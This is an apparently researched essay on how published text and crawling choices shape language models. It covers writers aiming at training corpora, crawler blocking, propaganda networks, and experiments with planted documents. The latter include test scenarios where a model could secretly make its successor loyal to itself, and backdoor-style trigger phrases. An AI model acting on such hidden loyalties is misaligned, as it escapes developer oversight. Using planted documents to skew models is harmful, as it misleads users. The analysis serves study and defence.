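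Models did best on text from years close to their own, and the loss grew steadily as the gap in years widened. Later text was harder to predict than earlier text. In the two corpora that extend past ChatGPT's release, a detector's estimate of machine text was flat until the end of 2022 and then rose sharply. The use of phrases such as "rich tapestry" followed the same pattern.

The experiment does not show that machine text made the later models worse. The researchers compared each model with one trained on text from the same year as the test text. This comparison measures the mismatch between years, not the quality of either year's text. Documents had also been getting longer and easier to compress since long before ChatGPT, and the sharpest change in topics came in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage. The researchers conclude that machine text cannot explain the long-term trends,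 though it may have accelerated them recently.

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) also uses real crawls, but to test whether models can learn about newer events without forgetting older ones. It trains six existing models further on educational web pages collected after their original data ends. To isolate the effect of machine text, researchers would need two sets of pages from the same crawl, matched for subject and length, with machine-written pages in only one of them. They would also have to test rare facts separately, since a model could forget many of them with hardly any change in its average loss.

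## Why people write for language models: the arguments

If models lose rare facts and unusual views first, anyone who holds such a view has a reason to publish it where crawlers will find it. A few writers have drawn this conclusion and now write partly for language models. Many more would rather keep their work out of training corpora. These choices matter because a model can learn a view only from text its developer has.

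### The case for writing

In The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, Dan Kagan-Kans traces the idea of writing for language models to Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who saw early that the models would keep improving as developers made them larger. In *You Should Write More Online*, first posted as a comment on the forum LessWrong in 2024, Gwern argued that people who stop publishing erase their knowledge, values and preferences from future models. In the podcast transcript *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), Gwern compared publishing to voting, because each text adds tokens that a model has to learn to predict, and values nobody has written down might as well not exist.

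Gwern also expects early text to multiply. Developers train models partly on the output of earlier models, so a document in an early corpus could influence later models' training data. Developers already multiply pages by having models rephrase them, but if they rephrase every page the same number of times, each writer's share of the text stays the same. A writer's share grows only if developers rephrase that writer's pages more often than other people's.

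The evidence that one writer can influence language models is anecdotal. Gwern reports that some models adopt a "Gwern" mentor persona when a conversation turns to the nature of language models. He also says that later models from several companies treated the journalist Kevin Roose badly because they had learned about the unsettling conversation he published with Microsoft's chatbot Sydney. Both men already had many readers, so their cases are weak evidence of what an unknown writer could achieve.

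Gwern advises people to record what a model could not infer, such as their preferences, judgements and how they felt at a particular time. A future system could infer a person's stable traits from almost any large body of their writing, but not what they thought of a film they saw once.

Tyler Cowen, an economist and blogger, has a more everyday reason. In *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening* (2025), he reports using language models at least ten times as often as Google and expects other people to follow. He argues that a writer who shifts the models' answers even slightly would then influence many readers. Cowen also values the lasting audience, because people forget nearly all thinkers, even famous ones, but a writer's great-grandchildren could ask a model trained on the work what the writer thought. He recommends writing on many subjects, including one's feelings, and making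 the text free to read. According to a New Yorker passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025), he began blogging about ordinary periods of his childhood around the same time so that future systems could write a good biography of him.

Technology writer Kevin Kelly predicts in The Technium's *Paying AIs to Read My Books* that authors will soon pay AI companies to include their books in training data. He argues that people increasingly accept a model's answer as final, so a book left out of that data will be unknown to nearly everyone. He also expects a book's influence to compound because models will probably keep what they learn today. That assumption is doubtful, because a new model trained from scratch won't retain the book unless the developer keeps it in the corpus or trains on an earlier model's output.

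### Scott Alexander's objections

In his Astral Codex Ten post *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander distinguishes three reasons people might write for models: to pass on their knowledge, to persuade models to share their beliefs, and to describe themselves so fully that a later system could recreate them.

Alexander accepts that teaching works for now. Chatbots sometimes refer him to his own posts, and he would be glad if they sent the next thousand people there too. But he expects that within a few years models will review evidence as well as he can, making his summary unnecessary. One reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that the best explainers draw on experience that nobody has written down, and that essayists also argue for what is important in the evidence. Alexander's objection is therefore strongest against reviews of published work and hardly applies to the first-hand material that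 Gwern recommends recording, because a model cannot review evidence that does not exist in text.

On persuasion, Alexander expects post-training to outweigh the corpus on contested questions. He argues that companies will train their models to be neutral about God, however many atheist or religious essays are on the web. Training for other purposes can also shift a model's views. He thinks helpfulness training, for example, pulls models towards Buddhism. This is a good objection for subjects that companies watch closely, but it is weaker for subjects on which few companies have a policy, such as how to run a small theatre or repair an old clock.

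Even if post-training changes or a model overcomes it, Alexander sees a dilemma. If the model averages all the opinions in its corpus, one essay is lost among millennia of writing on the subject, and only someone willing to publish, say, 5,000 related novels could shift the average. If the model reasons for itself, a superintelligent one would think far beyond anything the essay could add. Writing for models is worthwhile only if they fall somewhere between these extremes, and Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would put them there.

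A reader asked whether this was an argument against all writing. Alexander answered that human readers are not superintelligent, so he may think of arguments they have missed. They also haven't read everything, so a clearer version of an old argument may be new to them. Another reader pointed out that AI systems will first pass through a roughly human level, when they could learn from good writers. That reply applies only during that period. A more lasting one is that reasoning needs facts. A superintelligence could not deduce why one village closed its school, even if it could reconstruct the best case for atheism unaided.

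Kagan-Kans says the disagreement is over whether writers' influence on models grows or shrinks as the models improve. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher he interviewed, expects smarter models to depend less on human ideas, leaving writers "an overall rather uninspiring amount of influence". Kagan-Kans would write anyway, for the same reason people vote in elections they don't expect to decide.

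Alexander has no practical objection to being recreated, but he dislikes the idea. Imitations of his style capture the quirks he hates most, and he doubts that even an excellent copy would be him. He is also uneasy about steering future societies. He thinks a good future AI would already need basic commitments, such as freedom and fairness, before it would consult people like him. As for his remaining preferences, he believes a liberal should not impose them on others. An acquaintance with connections at major AI companies invited him to recommend books for a corpus meant to teach models wisdom, but he could not name one.

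### Reaching people through models

In *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke says he blogs to spread a few ideas about technology companies, and doesn't mind whether people come across them on his site, by word of mouth or in a chatbot's answer. He doesn't discuss the distant future. He agrees with Alexander that trying to shape a model's personality is pointless, because companies will take control of anything that works.

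Goedecke's argument centers on other people repeating a writer's ideas. Far more people have discussed "glue work", a phrase for the coordination that holds a team together, than have read the talk that made it popular. When he asked GPT-5 about coordination work, it used the phrase immediately. Ideas that people repeat will therefore take up more of the corpus than the writer's own pages do.

Goedecke therefore advises writers to write more and to avoid paywalls and pages that a crawler can't easily read. He rejects Cowen's suggestion, which Cowen himself calls conjecture, that writers should be nice to AI systems in case the systems return the favour. He argues that a model doesn't choose which training documents to favour, just as flattering Google doesn't raise a page in its rankings.

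Retrieval weakens the case for trying to get into the training corpus. In *Don’t write for LLMs, just record everything*, a 2026 LessWrong post, RobertM argues that a person can write down a method and give it to an already trained model, or publish it for the model to find in a search. Training still has the advantage that a model may apply what it learned to someone who has never heard of the writer and so would never ask for the writer's method. RobertM doubts that people who start now can achieve this, since they are decades behind established writers in word count and may face stricter filters. One commenter defended the pleasure of being "pretraining-famous", or known personally to everyone's coding agent and shopping assistant.

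### The dilution argument, worked through

Whether one writer's work is a "drop in the ocean", as Alexander puts it, depends on how much other text there is on the topic. Suppose a writer wrote 10 of the 2,000 documents on a topic, or 0.5%. If companies and individuals then add 18,000 machine-written documents, the writer's share falls to 0.05%. On a neglected topic with only 40 other documents, the same 10 would make up 20%.

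Two things can break this simple count. The machine documents may repeat the writer's claims, and the developer may give the writer's documents more weight than others. Let *k* be the number of the writer's documents, *N* the number by other people and *M* the number by machines. If a fraction *r* of the machine documents repeat the writer's claims, and the developer uses each of the writer's documents *w* times, the claims' share of the topic is

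$$s = \frac{wk + rM}{wk + N + M}$$

This assumes that nobody else made the claims at the start and that the developer uses every other document once.

| Case | Share of documents making the writer's claims |
|---|---|
| 10 documents among 2,000 | 0.5% |
| 18,000 machine documents added, none repeating the claims | 0.05% |
| The same, but 1% of machine documents repeat the claims | 0.95% |
| None repeat the claims, but the developer uses the writer's documents seven times | 0.35% |
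| The same, and filters remove nine-tenths of the machine documents | 1.8% |
| 10 documents among 40 others on a neglected topic | 20% |
| The neglected topic after the same ninefold addition | 2% |

The writer's claims keep their original share if 0.5% of the machine documents repeat them, which would happen if models expressed each view in proportion to how often it appeared in their training data. Models usually repeat common views disproportionately often, so an unusual claim will probably lose share. A claim that many people have already adopted may gain share, although the writer's name can easily drop out.

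Weighting has a smaller effect at realistic values. The Olmo team repeated its best pages up to seven times, but without better filtering, a writer would need a weight of about ten to cancel this much dilution. Other trusted writers would get extra weight too.

A view's share of documents is also an imperfect measure of its influence. One reader of Astral Codex Ten noted that a model learns to continue an atheist's text as an atheist would and a believer's as a believer would, so it does not simply average their opinions. It may therefore produce a view found in 0.05% of the documents on a topic when a question calls for it, but never by default. Experiments that train models on planted documents measure influence more directly than document counts do.

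### What this rewards

Writers have more influence on neglected topics, because ten documents make up a larger share of the text there. This advantage lasts only while the topic stays neglected. In the example, adding nine times as much machine text as already exists cuts the writer's share by nine-tenths on both the small topic and the large one.

Writers who want to reach language models also have reason to publish where developers are likely to keep the text. Contributors to the LessWrong discussion *where should one post to get into the training data* suggested the code-sharing site GitHub, or releasing one's collected writing as a ready-made dataset. They thought less of Reddit, which now blocks most scrapers and charges for access. Public relations firms similarly try to get information into chatbot answers. Kagan-Kans reports that they recommend clear structure and many headings, and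 have found that chatbots tend to favour information from high-quality outlets, which is of little use to writers without access to those outlets.

Anyone with a language model can publish many documents. The writer in the example could recover the original 0.5% by publishing about 100 documents instead of 10. Exact copies would not help, since developers remove duplicates, but a model can easily produce a hundred different versions. If every writer on the topic did the same, their shares would return to where they started and the corpus would hold ten times as much text on the topic. When Gwern advised writers to ask whether their text is useful for a model to learn, one reader replied that every search-engine spammer would say yes.

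### Reasons to withhold text

Most professional authors want to prevent their work from being used to train language models without permission. *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (Gero, Desai and colleagues, 2025) cites a late 2023 survey of 2,400 members of the Authors Guild, an American professional body, which found nearly universal opposition. The survey does not measure how many would agree if a company asked them.

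Gero and colleagues interviewed 33 novelists, poets, fan fiction writers and other authors in the United States and Canada. Many accepted that other people would learn from their work and imitate it, but they expected credit, payment or some say in return. They objected more to the companies' power than to the technology. Several would have contributed to a model for a purpose they supported, such as teaching people to read, but did not believe anyone could hold a company to that purpose.

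The interviewees also made Alexander's point about scale. One novelist described being "a little drop of water in a huge ocean", and a journalist did not want a cheque for 23 cents. A 100,000-word book is about 0.6 megabytes of text, less than a millionth of the 700 gigabytes that Gero and colleagues give for GPT-3's training data. A writer can therefore expect little money for contributing a book and little effect on the model from refusing.

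Others wanted to take part. A novelist who had never used a language model thought that influencing how one "thinks" might secure a place in history more surely than an encyclopaedia entry. Two writers from under-represented racial groups were keen to contribute, one of them because they thought models needed more diversity. A Black writer feared that models would instead blend such work into art without any racial identity, benefiting people already in power. The sample was small and deliberately varied, so it cannot show how common each attitude is.

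Lawsuits give authors only limited control. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated copies of about 500,000 books, or $3,000 a book, which Kelly expects authors to split with their publishers. But the judge held that training on lawfully obtained books is fair use, so under that ruling an author can't stop a developer from buying a book and training on it. Kelly found four of his own books on the list of pirated books and felt honoured.

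A paywall or a blocked crawler keeps text out of training data, at least at companies that respect the restriction. Researchers have found that the main AI crawlers generally obey robots.txt, although compliance is voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that by September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites and 25.2% of the top thousand fully blocked OpenAI's GPTBot.

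Goedecke concedes that writing for models makes no sense for people who sell their writing, since a chatbot may give readers a fair substitute for free. People who can afford to give text away often have another income or something to promote. Privacy is another reason to withhold writing, because models can sometimes identify an anonymous author by style. Gwern acknowledges this risk but thinks people who "go dark" because of it are being short-sighted.

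### Whose text remains

Withholding text has the opposite effect to dilution, because it raises the share of the writers who remain. If a writer has 10 of the 2,000 documents on a topic and other writers withhold 1,000, the writer's share doubles from 0.5% to 1%. When some groups withhold more often than others, the balance of views changes even if the remaining writers add nothing new.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured this among 3,668 news outlets, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

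| Outlets rated as | Share that block GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High in factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed in factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low in factual reporting | 3.7% |

Suppose that neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets each published a third of all news text. If GPTBot respected these blocks, the neutral share of what it could collect would fall from 33% to 19%. The left-leaning share would rise to 37% and the right-leaning share to 44%.

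Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found a similar gap. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. In archived copies, the figure for reputable sites rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the figure for misinformation sites stayed below 10%. Both studies used the same rating website, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

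Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also classified about 15,000 websites without using those ratings, by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared them on Twitter. Among sites with a balanced audience, 18.5% barred GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of strongly Democratic sites and 7.0% of strongly Republican ones. Moderate sources therefore withdraw more often on both measures, but the large difference between left and right appears only in the ratings.

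Training data shows signs of the same shift. In FineWeb, the share of text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0% between 2020 and 2025, a relative increase of about 12%. But elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report increases of 54.6% for left-wing sites and 43.5% for right-wing ones between the periods before and after 2023, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. They do not claim that blocking caused it, and partisan sites may simply have published more.

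Blocking has not made the corpus less educational by the one measure tried. The share of FineWeb that a quality classifier rated as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. More than 20% of the educational text collected before 2024 came from sites that now refuse Common Crawl's robot. Developers can still get that text from old crawls, but not the newer work from those sites.

Some publishers' text is missing only for certain developers. The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde, among others, admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but refuse its competitors'. A company with many licences can fill the gap that blocking leaves, but an open project that relies on Common Crawl cannot.

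Withdrawing human-written text from a corpus also raises its machine share, but only modestly. If machine text makes up 24% of a crawl and owners withdraw a tenth of the human text, the machine share rises to 26%.

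## Whether planted documents change models: tests

Researchers can test whether planted documents change a model's behavior by training otherwise identical models with and without them, or by asking finished chatbots about claims that someone has published in bulk. A writer's share of the text on a topic does not alone show this effect.

### Documents about good and bad AI

Much of what people write about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes it deceiving or harming people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to behave that way.

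They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. They trained one model on this corpus unchanged. For another, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI, which cut about 9% of the corpus. They trained the other two on the unchanged corpus plus about 7.5 million synthetic documents each. These documents imitated news articles, research papers, film summaries and other genres, and described an AI facing a tempting choice. The AI chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

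The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two actions to choose from. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The misalignment score is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the bad action. The team presented every scenario in eight versions, using four wordings of the prompt and listing the actions in both orders for each wording. They varied the order because small models often favour whichever option comes first.

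The model trained on the unchanged corpus scored 45%, and the one trained with added documents about good AI scored 9%. Removing text about AI helped less, lowering the score to 31%. These scores come from the 2,671 scenarios that the team had generated documents to match. On the other 1,503, which had no matching documents, the good-AI documents lowered the score from 40% to 6%, so the model had not simply memorised answers.

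The 45% is harder to interpret because choosing at random would score 50%, as would always choosing the first option. The model trained on the unchanged corpus also had the strongest bias towards one answer position, so its score may reflect near-random answers more than a tendency to misbehave. The documents clearly changed the model's choices, but the fall of 36 points is weak evidence that ordinary web text makes models misbehave.

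The team then gave all the models the same post-training, using about 2.15 million sample conversations and 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The last column of the table shows scores when the model was also told to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

| Documents added | Before post-training | After | After, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| None, and text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
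| Good AI, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good AI, only at the very end | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Bad AI, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad AI, only at the very end | 74% | 46% | 43% |

Most of the benefit of the good-AI documents survived post-training. The bad-AI documents had an inconsistent effect. After post-training, the model that had received them throughout scored better than the model that had received none. The researchers suspect that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to correct, so writers who warn about dangerous AI need not assume that their warnings make models more dangerous.

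Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting in a real situation. The team had the resources to train each model only once, and the safety examples used in post-training dealt mainly with users misusing models, not with the dilemmas in the test. Olmo 2, an ordinary open model of similar size, scored 8% with the same instruction, so developers can reach that level without these documents.

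### How much text the effect required

The added documents made up about 1% of the training tokens, or 5.5 billion, which is as much text as 41,000 novels of 100,000 words. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 1% would be 59 billion tokens, or about 440,000 such novels. Nobody has established whether a larger corpus needs the same share of added documents or only the same number.

The effect of the synthetic documents may depend on their share of the text about their specific topic. The blocklist removed nine times as much text as the team added, but the removed text covered AI in general, and very little of it can have described an AI weighing the particular choices in the test. The synthetic documents therefore probably dominated that narrow subject. This fits the earlier calculation that a writer has the most influence on neglected topics.

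At the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, the documents would cost about $55,000 to generate, and 59 billion tokens would cost $590,000. A company or a government could afford either. Getting the documents into the corpus would be harder. Tice and colleagues inserted theirs directly, but an outsider's pages must be crawled and then pass filtering and deduplication.

Unlike outside writers, developers can also choose when a model sees a document. The models that received documents "only at the very end" had 500 million synthetic tokens mixed into their last billion training tokens. That was less than 0.1% of their training text, yet the good-AI documents worked almost as well as ten times as much synthetic text spread throughout training.

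Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a larger advantage for early text. They had a language model write short first-person comments on training documents, based on a written set of values, and inserted one in about 10% of the documents, which added only 0.55% to the training text. Models of 3 billion parameters that received the comments throughout training followed the values more closely than models that received the same comments only near the end. They also chose risky actions less often in unfamiliar dilemmas, by 19 percentage points. The gap was about 4 points for smaller models trained on less text.

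The two teams used different tests and kinds of text, which may explain why they disagree about timing. Minder and colleagues' method is even harder for an outsider to copy. They placed a special marker before each comment, used the same marker for the assistant in post-training, and wrote post-training examples in the same persona. When those examples did not match the persona, the benefits shrank.

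### Silverbook's novels

One outsider, Aaron Silverbook, tried to change how models behave by supplying stories. In his funding proposal, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he guessed that training corpora held about 700 million words of fiction about misbehaving AI and 300 million about well-behaved AI. He estimated that doubling the amount about well-behaved AI would cost about $7,000, because a language model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars. He conceded that "any alignment strategy which hinges on the internet being nice is already doomed", but later received a grant from a programme associated with Astral Codex Ten.

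The first result was 5,000 novels that retell older plots with a helpful AI character, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. Silverbook explains in his announcement that he borrowed plots because models were bad at ending stories at the right point. Readers had suggested about 200 plots, but most gave the models too little guidance.

He then produced 40,000 shorter stories about invented angelic beings who are always good to people. The idea came from other researchers, who suggested avoiding the existing stories about AI by training a model on stories about a new kind of being, then telling the model that it is one. Each story illustrated three principles from Anthropic's constitution for its models. Some principles were hard to dramatise, since a story about avoiding racism seemed to need a very racist villain. Silverbook puts his total output at about a billion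 tokens, but the reported sizes of the two collections add up to closer to 1.4 billion.

Tice and colleagues tested both collections by adding them to the last 50 billion tokens of training. Both worked much less well than the team's own documents. The angel stories lowered the misalignment score when the researchers told the model that it was one of the beings. But they compared this score with that of the model trained on the unchanged corpus, while the models trained on stories had learned from the filtered corpus, so filtering may account for some of the improvement.

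The researchers offer several explanations for the weak results. Most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, while the team's own documents dealt almost entirely with an AI's decisions and also resembled the test. The stories mostly showed good conduct when little was at stake, and a small model may not carry that over to a dilemma about deceiving its developers.

Silverbook became more doubtful about fiction. In *Special persona training hyperstition progress report 2*, he concludes that short, direct and repetitive statements seem to work better, and that his stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough for training. He also worries that telling a model it is an angel will confuse it. One reader suggested keeping the theme but making it an accurate metaphor for how developers build a model. Another proposed stories in which the AI has to choose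 well under pressure. Researchers have not yet tested either idea.

The project suggests that a writer who wants to influence a model's conduct would do better to state plainly what an AI should do, and why, than to write a novel about a kind robot. It doesn't show that publishing stories online influences models, because the researchers took the collections directly from Silverbook.

### Why audits of propaganda disagree

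Some publishers already operate on a far larger scale. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentary in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, but two of its English-language sites each had only about 1,000 visitors a month. Researchers suspect that it publishes mainly for search engines and language models.

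Estimates of its success vary widely because the audits asked different questions and counted different things.

| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each presented in three ways | Answers that repeated the claim, even with a caution | 34% of 450 answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions about disputed claims | Answers that confirmed a false claim | 5% of 416 answers |
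| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions about the war, in five languages | Answers that cited any Russian state-attributed source | 18% of 300 answers |

The highest figure comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots. For each claim, it used a neutral question, then a question that assumed the claim was true, and then a request designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round safeguards. Two-thirds of the prompts therefore pushed the chatbot towards the false answer.

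Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reused some of the claims NewsGuard had tested but asked about them more neutrally. NewsGuard had asked why Ukraine's president banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, and six of ten chatbots repeated the claim, although no such ban existed. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked for a yes or no answer on whether he had banned it. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, which makes it impossible to say how much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from wording.

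*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) tests the effect of wording more cleanly, because the same four chatbots answered neutral and slanted questions on the same subjects. They cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to those that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. Only two of the links led to the Pravda network. A citation is also a weaker sign of influence than a repeated falsehood, since a chatbot may cite a source to dispute it.

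A lack of other sources also matters. Alyukov and colleagues put each question to the chatbots 32 times. On three widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, none of the 96 answers cited Pravda. On NewsGuard's claims, 14 of 160 answers did, and on five very specific claims, including one that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, 20 of 160 did. Researchers call a topic with few reliable sources a data void. A chatbot that searches for the Armenian laboratories may find little except the invented story.

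The team concludes that its results reflect these gaps more than successful manipulation. Both explanations can be true, because publishing many articles has the most effect on subjects nobody else has written about. An analysis in Lawfare describes how propagandists can exploit data voids by spreading a story across fringe outlets. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network aiming at such gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies nearly everything. Their argument about intent is reasonable, but a reader with an obscure question gets the same bad answer whether or not the network targeted the gap.

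### Retrieval or training

These audits reveal little about training, because chatbots can find propaganda online when they answer. Alyukov and colleagues say in an appendix that every chatbot they tested could search the web without being told to.

Their figures suggest that retrieval explains most of the citations. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, Grok gave six, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave none. Copilot and ChatGPT both run on OpenAI's models, so the difference between them probably comes from how they search. Gemini never cited Pravda but gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim. Those errors could have come from training, other websites or hallucination.

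The distinction matters because a company can block a site from its search results at once but cannot easily remove what a model has already learned. Blocking remains incomplete in practice. In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU sanctioned outlet* that Gemini and other chatbots had cited an outlet under EU sanctions.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looks for propaganda in training data itself. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, found that Common Crawl contained about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if all were in a single monthly crawl, they would make up only about 0.002% of it.

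The researchers tested what Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta, had retained by giving it the opening of a known article and letting it continue. They could not test Pravda this way, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had captured at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Most of the text from a Chinese-linked network never reached Common Crawl, because the network's pages loaded it with scripts that the crawler does not run.

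A model can recite an article without treating its claims as true, so these tests do not establish DFRLab's prediction that Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. Developers can also remove known sites from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model trained without the network's domains. NewsGuard points out, however, that the network keeps adding domains and that its claims also appear elsewhere. For example, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda pages.

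### State media and political answers

The best evidence that published text changes a model's political answers concerns Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a public training corpus with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the corpus's Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so other people had copied most of the text.

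The team then continued training a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on scripted articles. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on 6,400 of these articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. If the training had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. Training on other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable, but less so. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied that China was an autocracy, whereas the original had said it was.

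This shows that a modest number of documents can change a model's political stance under favourable conditions. Llama 2's earlier training data contained little Chinese text to counteract the new articles, which were added at the end of its training. The same 6,400 articles might have no visible effect if they were scattered through a large Chinese corpus.

Commercial models show a pattern that fits the experiment. In 75% of comparisons, human raters judged GPT-3.5's answers about China more favourable to the government when the question was in Chinese. Across 37 countries, models asked in the local language were also more favourable to governments where the press was less free. These comparisons can't separate the effect of state media from that of everything else written in a language, and the researchers say none of their studies is decisive on its own.

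The origin of a model's training text doesn't always predict how it responds to political claims. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four models built on the same base but adapted for different language communities. When asked in Russian, the model adapted for Russian users rejected Russian wartime claims most strongly, and the one adapted for Ukrainian users rejected them least.

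### A narrow behaviour and a broad belief

Other experiments have shown that a small number of planted documents can teach a model a narrow behaviour, such as an odd response to one unusual phrase. DFRLab cites this work as a reason to worry about propaganda, but the experiments do not show that so few documents can change a broad belief.

The difference is how much other text is about the same subject. If nobody else uses the phrase, 200 planted documents are all the evidence a model has about it, however large the corpus. The same 200 documents would be 0.02% of a million documents about whether vaccines are safe. A belief about vaccine safety also affects the answers to thousands of differently worded questions, while an implanted behaviour only has to appear when the phrase does.

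An obscure factual claim falls between the two. Few other documents contradict it, so a small number of planted documents may be enough to make a model repeat it when asked about it. They would not necessarily change its answers on other topics.

### What writers can expect

These tests offer some encouragement to people who want to preserve specific facts. In DFRLab's test, Llama 3.1 correctly recalled the phone number and web address of a company that had appeared in press releases. This suggests that a model is more likely to recall a record of something nobody else has described than another essay on a popular subject. It doesn't show that a model will recall a page published only once, because press releases often appear on many sites.

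The volumes of text involved are discouraging for someone who hopes to change a model's values. An essayist who publishes five million words over a lifetime produces about 6.7 million tokens. Tice and colleagues used a 1% share of the corpus, and in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, the essayist's work would be about one nine-thousandth of that share. The essayist could come closer to 1% of the text on a narrow subject, or of the last stage of training if a developer chose the essays for it. Alexander's objection that post-training will override such text is only partly right, since much of the effect survived post-training in these small models. However, the companies with the strongest models use far more extensive post-training.

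Nobody has published a controlled test of the case Gwern and Cowen have in mind, where one person's essays reach a large model through an ordinary crawl. Researchers could run a small version by training two models on the same corpus, with and without one author's work, and asking both about that author's preferences and unusual opinions. None of these experiments tests whether a model could recreate a person from their writing.

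## Search and publishing: traffic, costs and content audits

Most people who publish for a living rely on search engines to bring them readers. Search engines affect future training corpora in two ways. They determine whether machine-written pages find an audience, and the advertising revenue from the traffic they send pays for much of the human writing that models learn from.

### How machine-written pages rank

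*How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, a study by the agency Graphite, covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms, collected in June 2025. A detector from the company Surfer classified 14% of the English articles and lists in these results as mostly machine-written. The share was 7% in first position and rose above the average after the tenth. For search terms that returned both kinds of page, Graphite compared one of each, picked at random, and the human-written page tended to rank higher.

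Detector error makes this contrast look smaller than it is. In another test by Graphite, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human-written articles and missed 0.6% of machine-written ones. If those rates hold for search results, correcting for them lowers the overall share from 14% to about 10% and the share in first position from 7% to about 3%.

Graphite concludes that machine-written content performs badly in search by comparing its share of Google's results with its share of new articles, which is about half. This comparison exaggerates the disadvantage, since many of the articles in Google's results are older than ChatGPT. If only 28% of the results were newer, and half of those were machine-written, 14% of the results would be machine-written even if the search engine had no preference. Age could also explain some of the difference in rank, because older pages have had more time to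 attract links. Graphite doesn't report how old the articles were, though it warns that the effect of any one factor on ranking is hard to isolate.

The evidence from Bing seems to conflict with Graphite's. Mostly machine-written sites, 13.6% of those that He and Govindan judged, ranked almost as high as the others. Graphite found a similar share, and the conclusions differ mainly because the teams used different benchmarks. Graphite compared its share with new articles, while He and Govindan compared theirs with a sample of websites from 2020 to 2026, of which only 7.3% are machine-written. Both findings about rankings can be right, because Graphite found the largest shortage of machine-written articles in the top three positions, which would barely change the median position of 12 that He and Govindan report. Google may also be better than Bing at ranking such pages low.

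Many machine-written sites benefit from an old domain. Of those that He and Govindan found through Bing, 67.6% had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. Some owners had taken over abandoned domains. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a non-profit, and later carried generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Other sites had switched from human to machine writing and then published faster. Among sites with a steady record before ChatGPT, the typical machine-written site had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages afterwards, compared with 0.7 times for the typical other site.

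### Answer engines

An answer engine is a chatbot, such as ChatGPT with web search, that cites the pages it retrieves. Graphite's estimate that 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity were machine-written is based on questions it made from 1,000 of its search terms.

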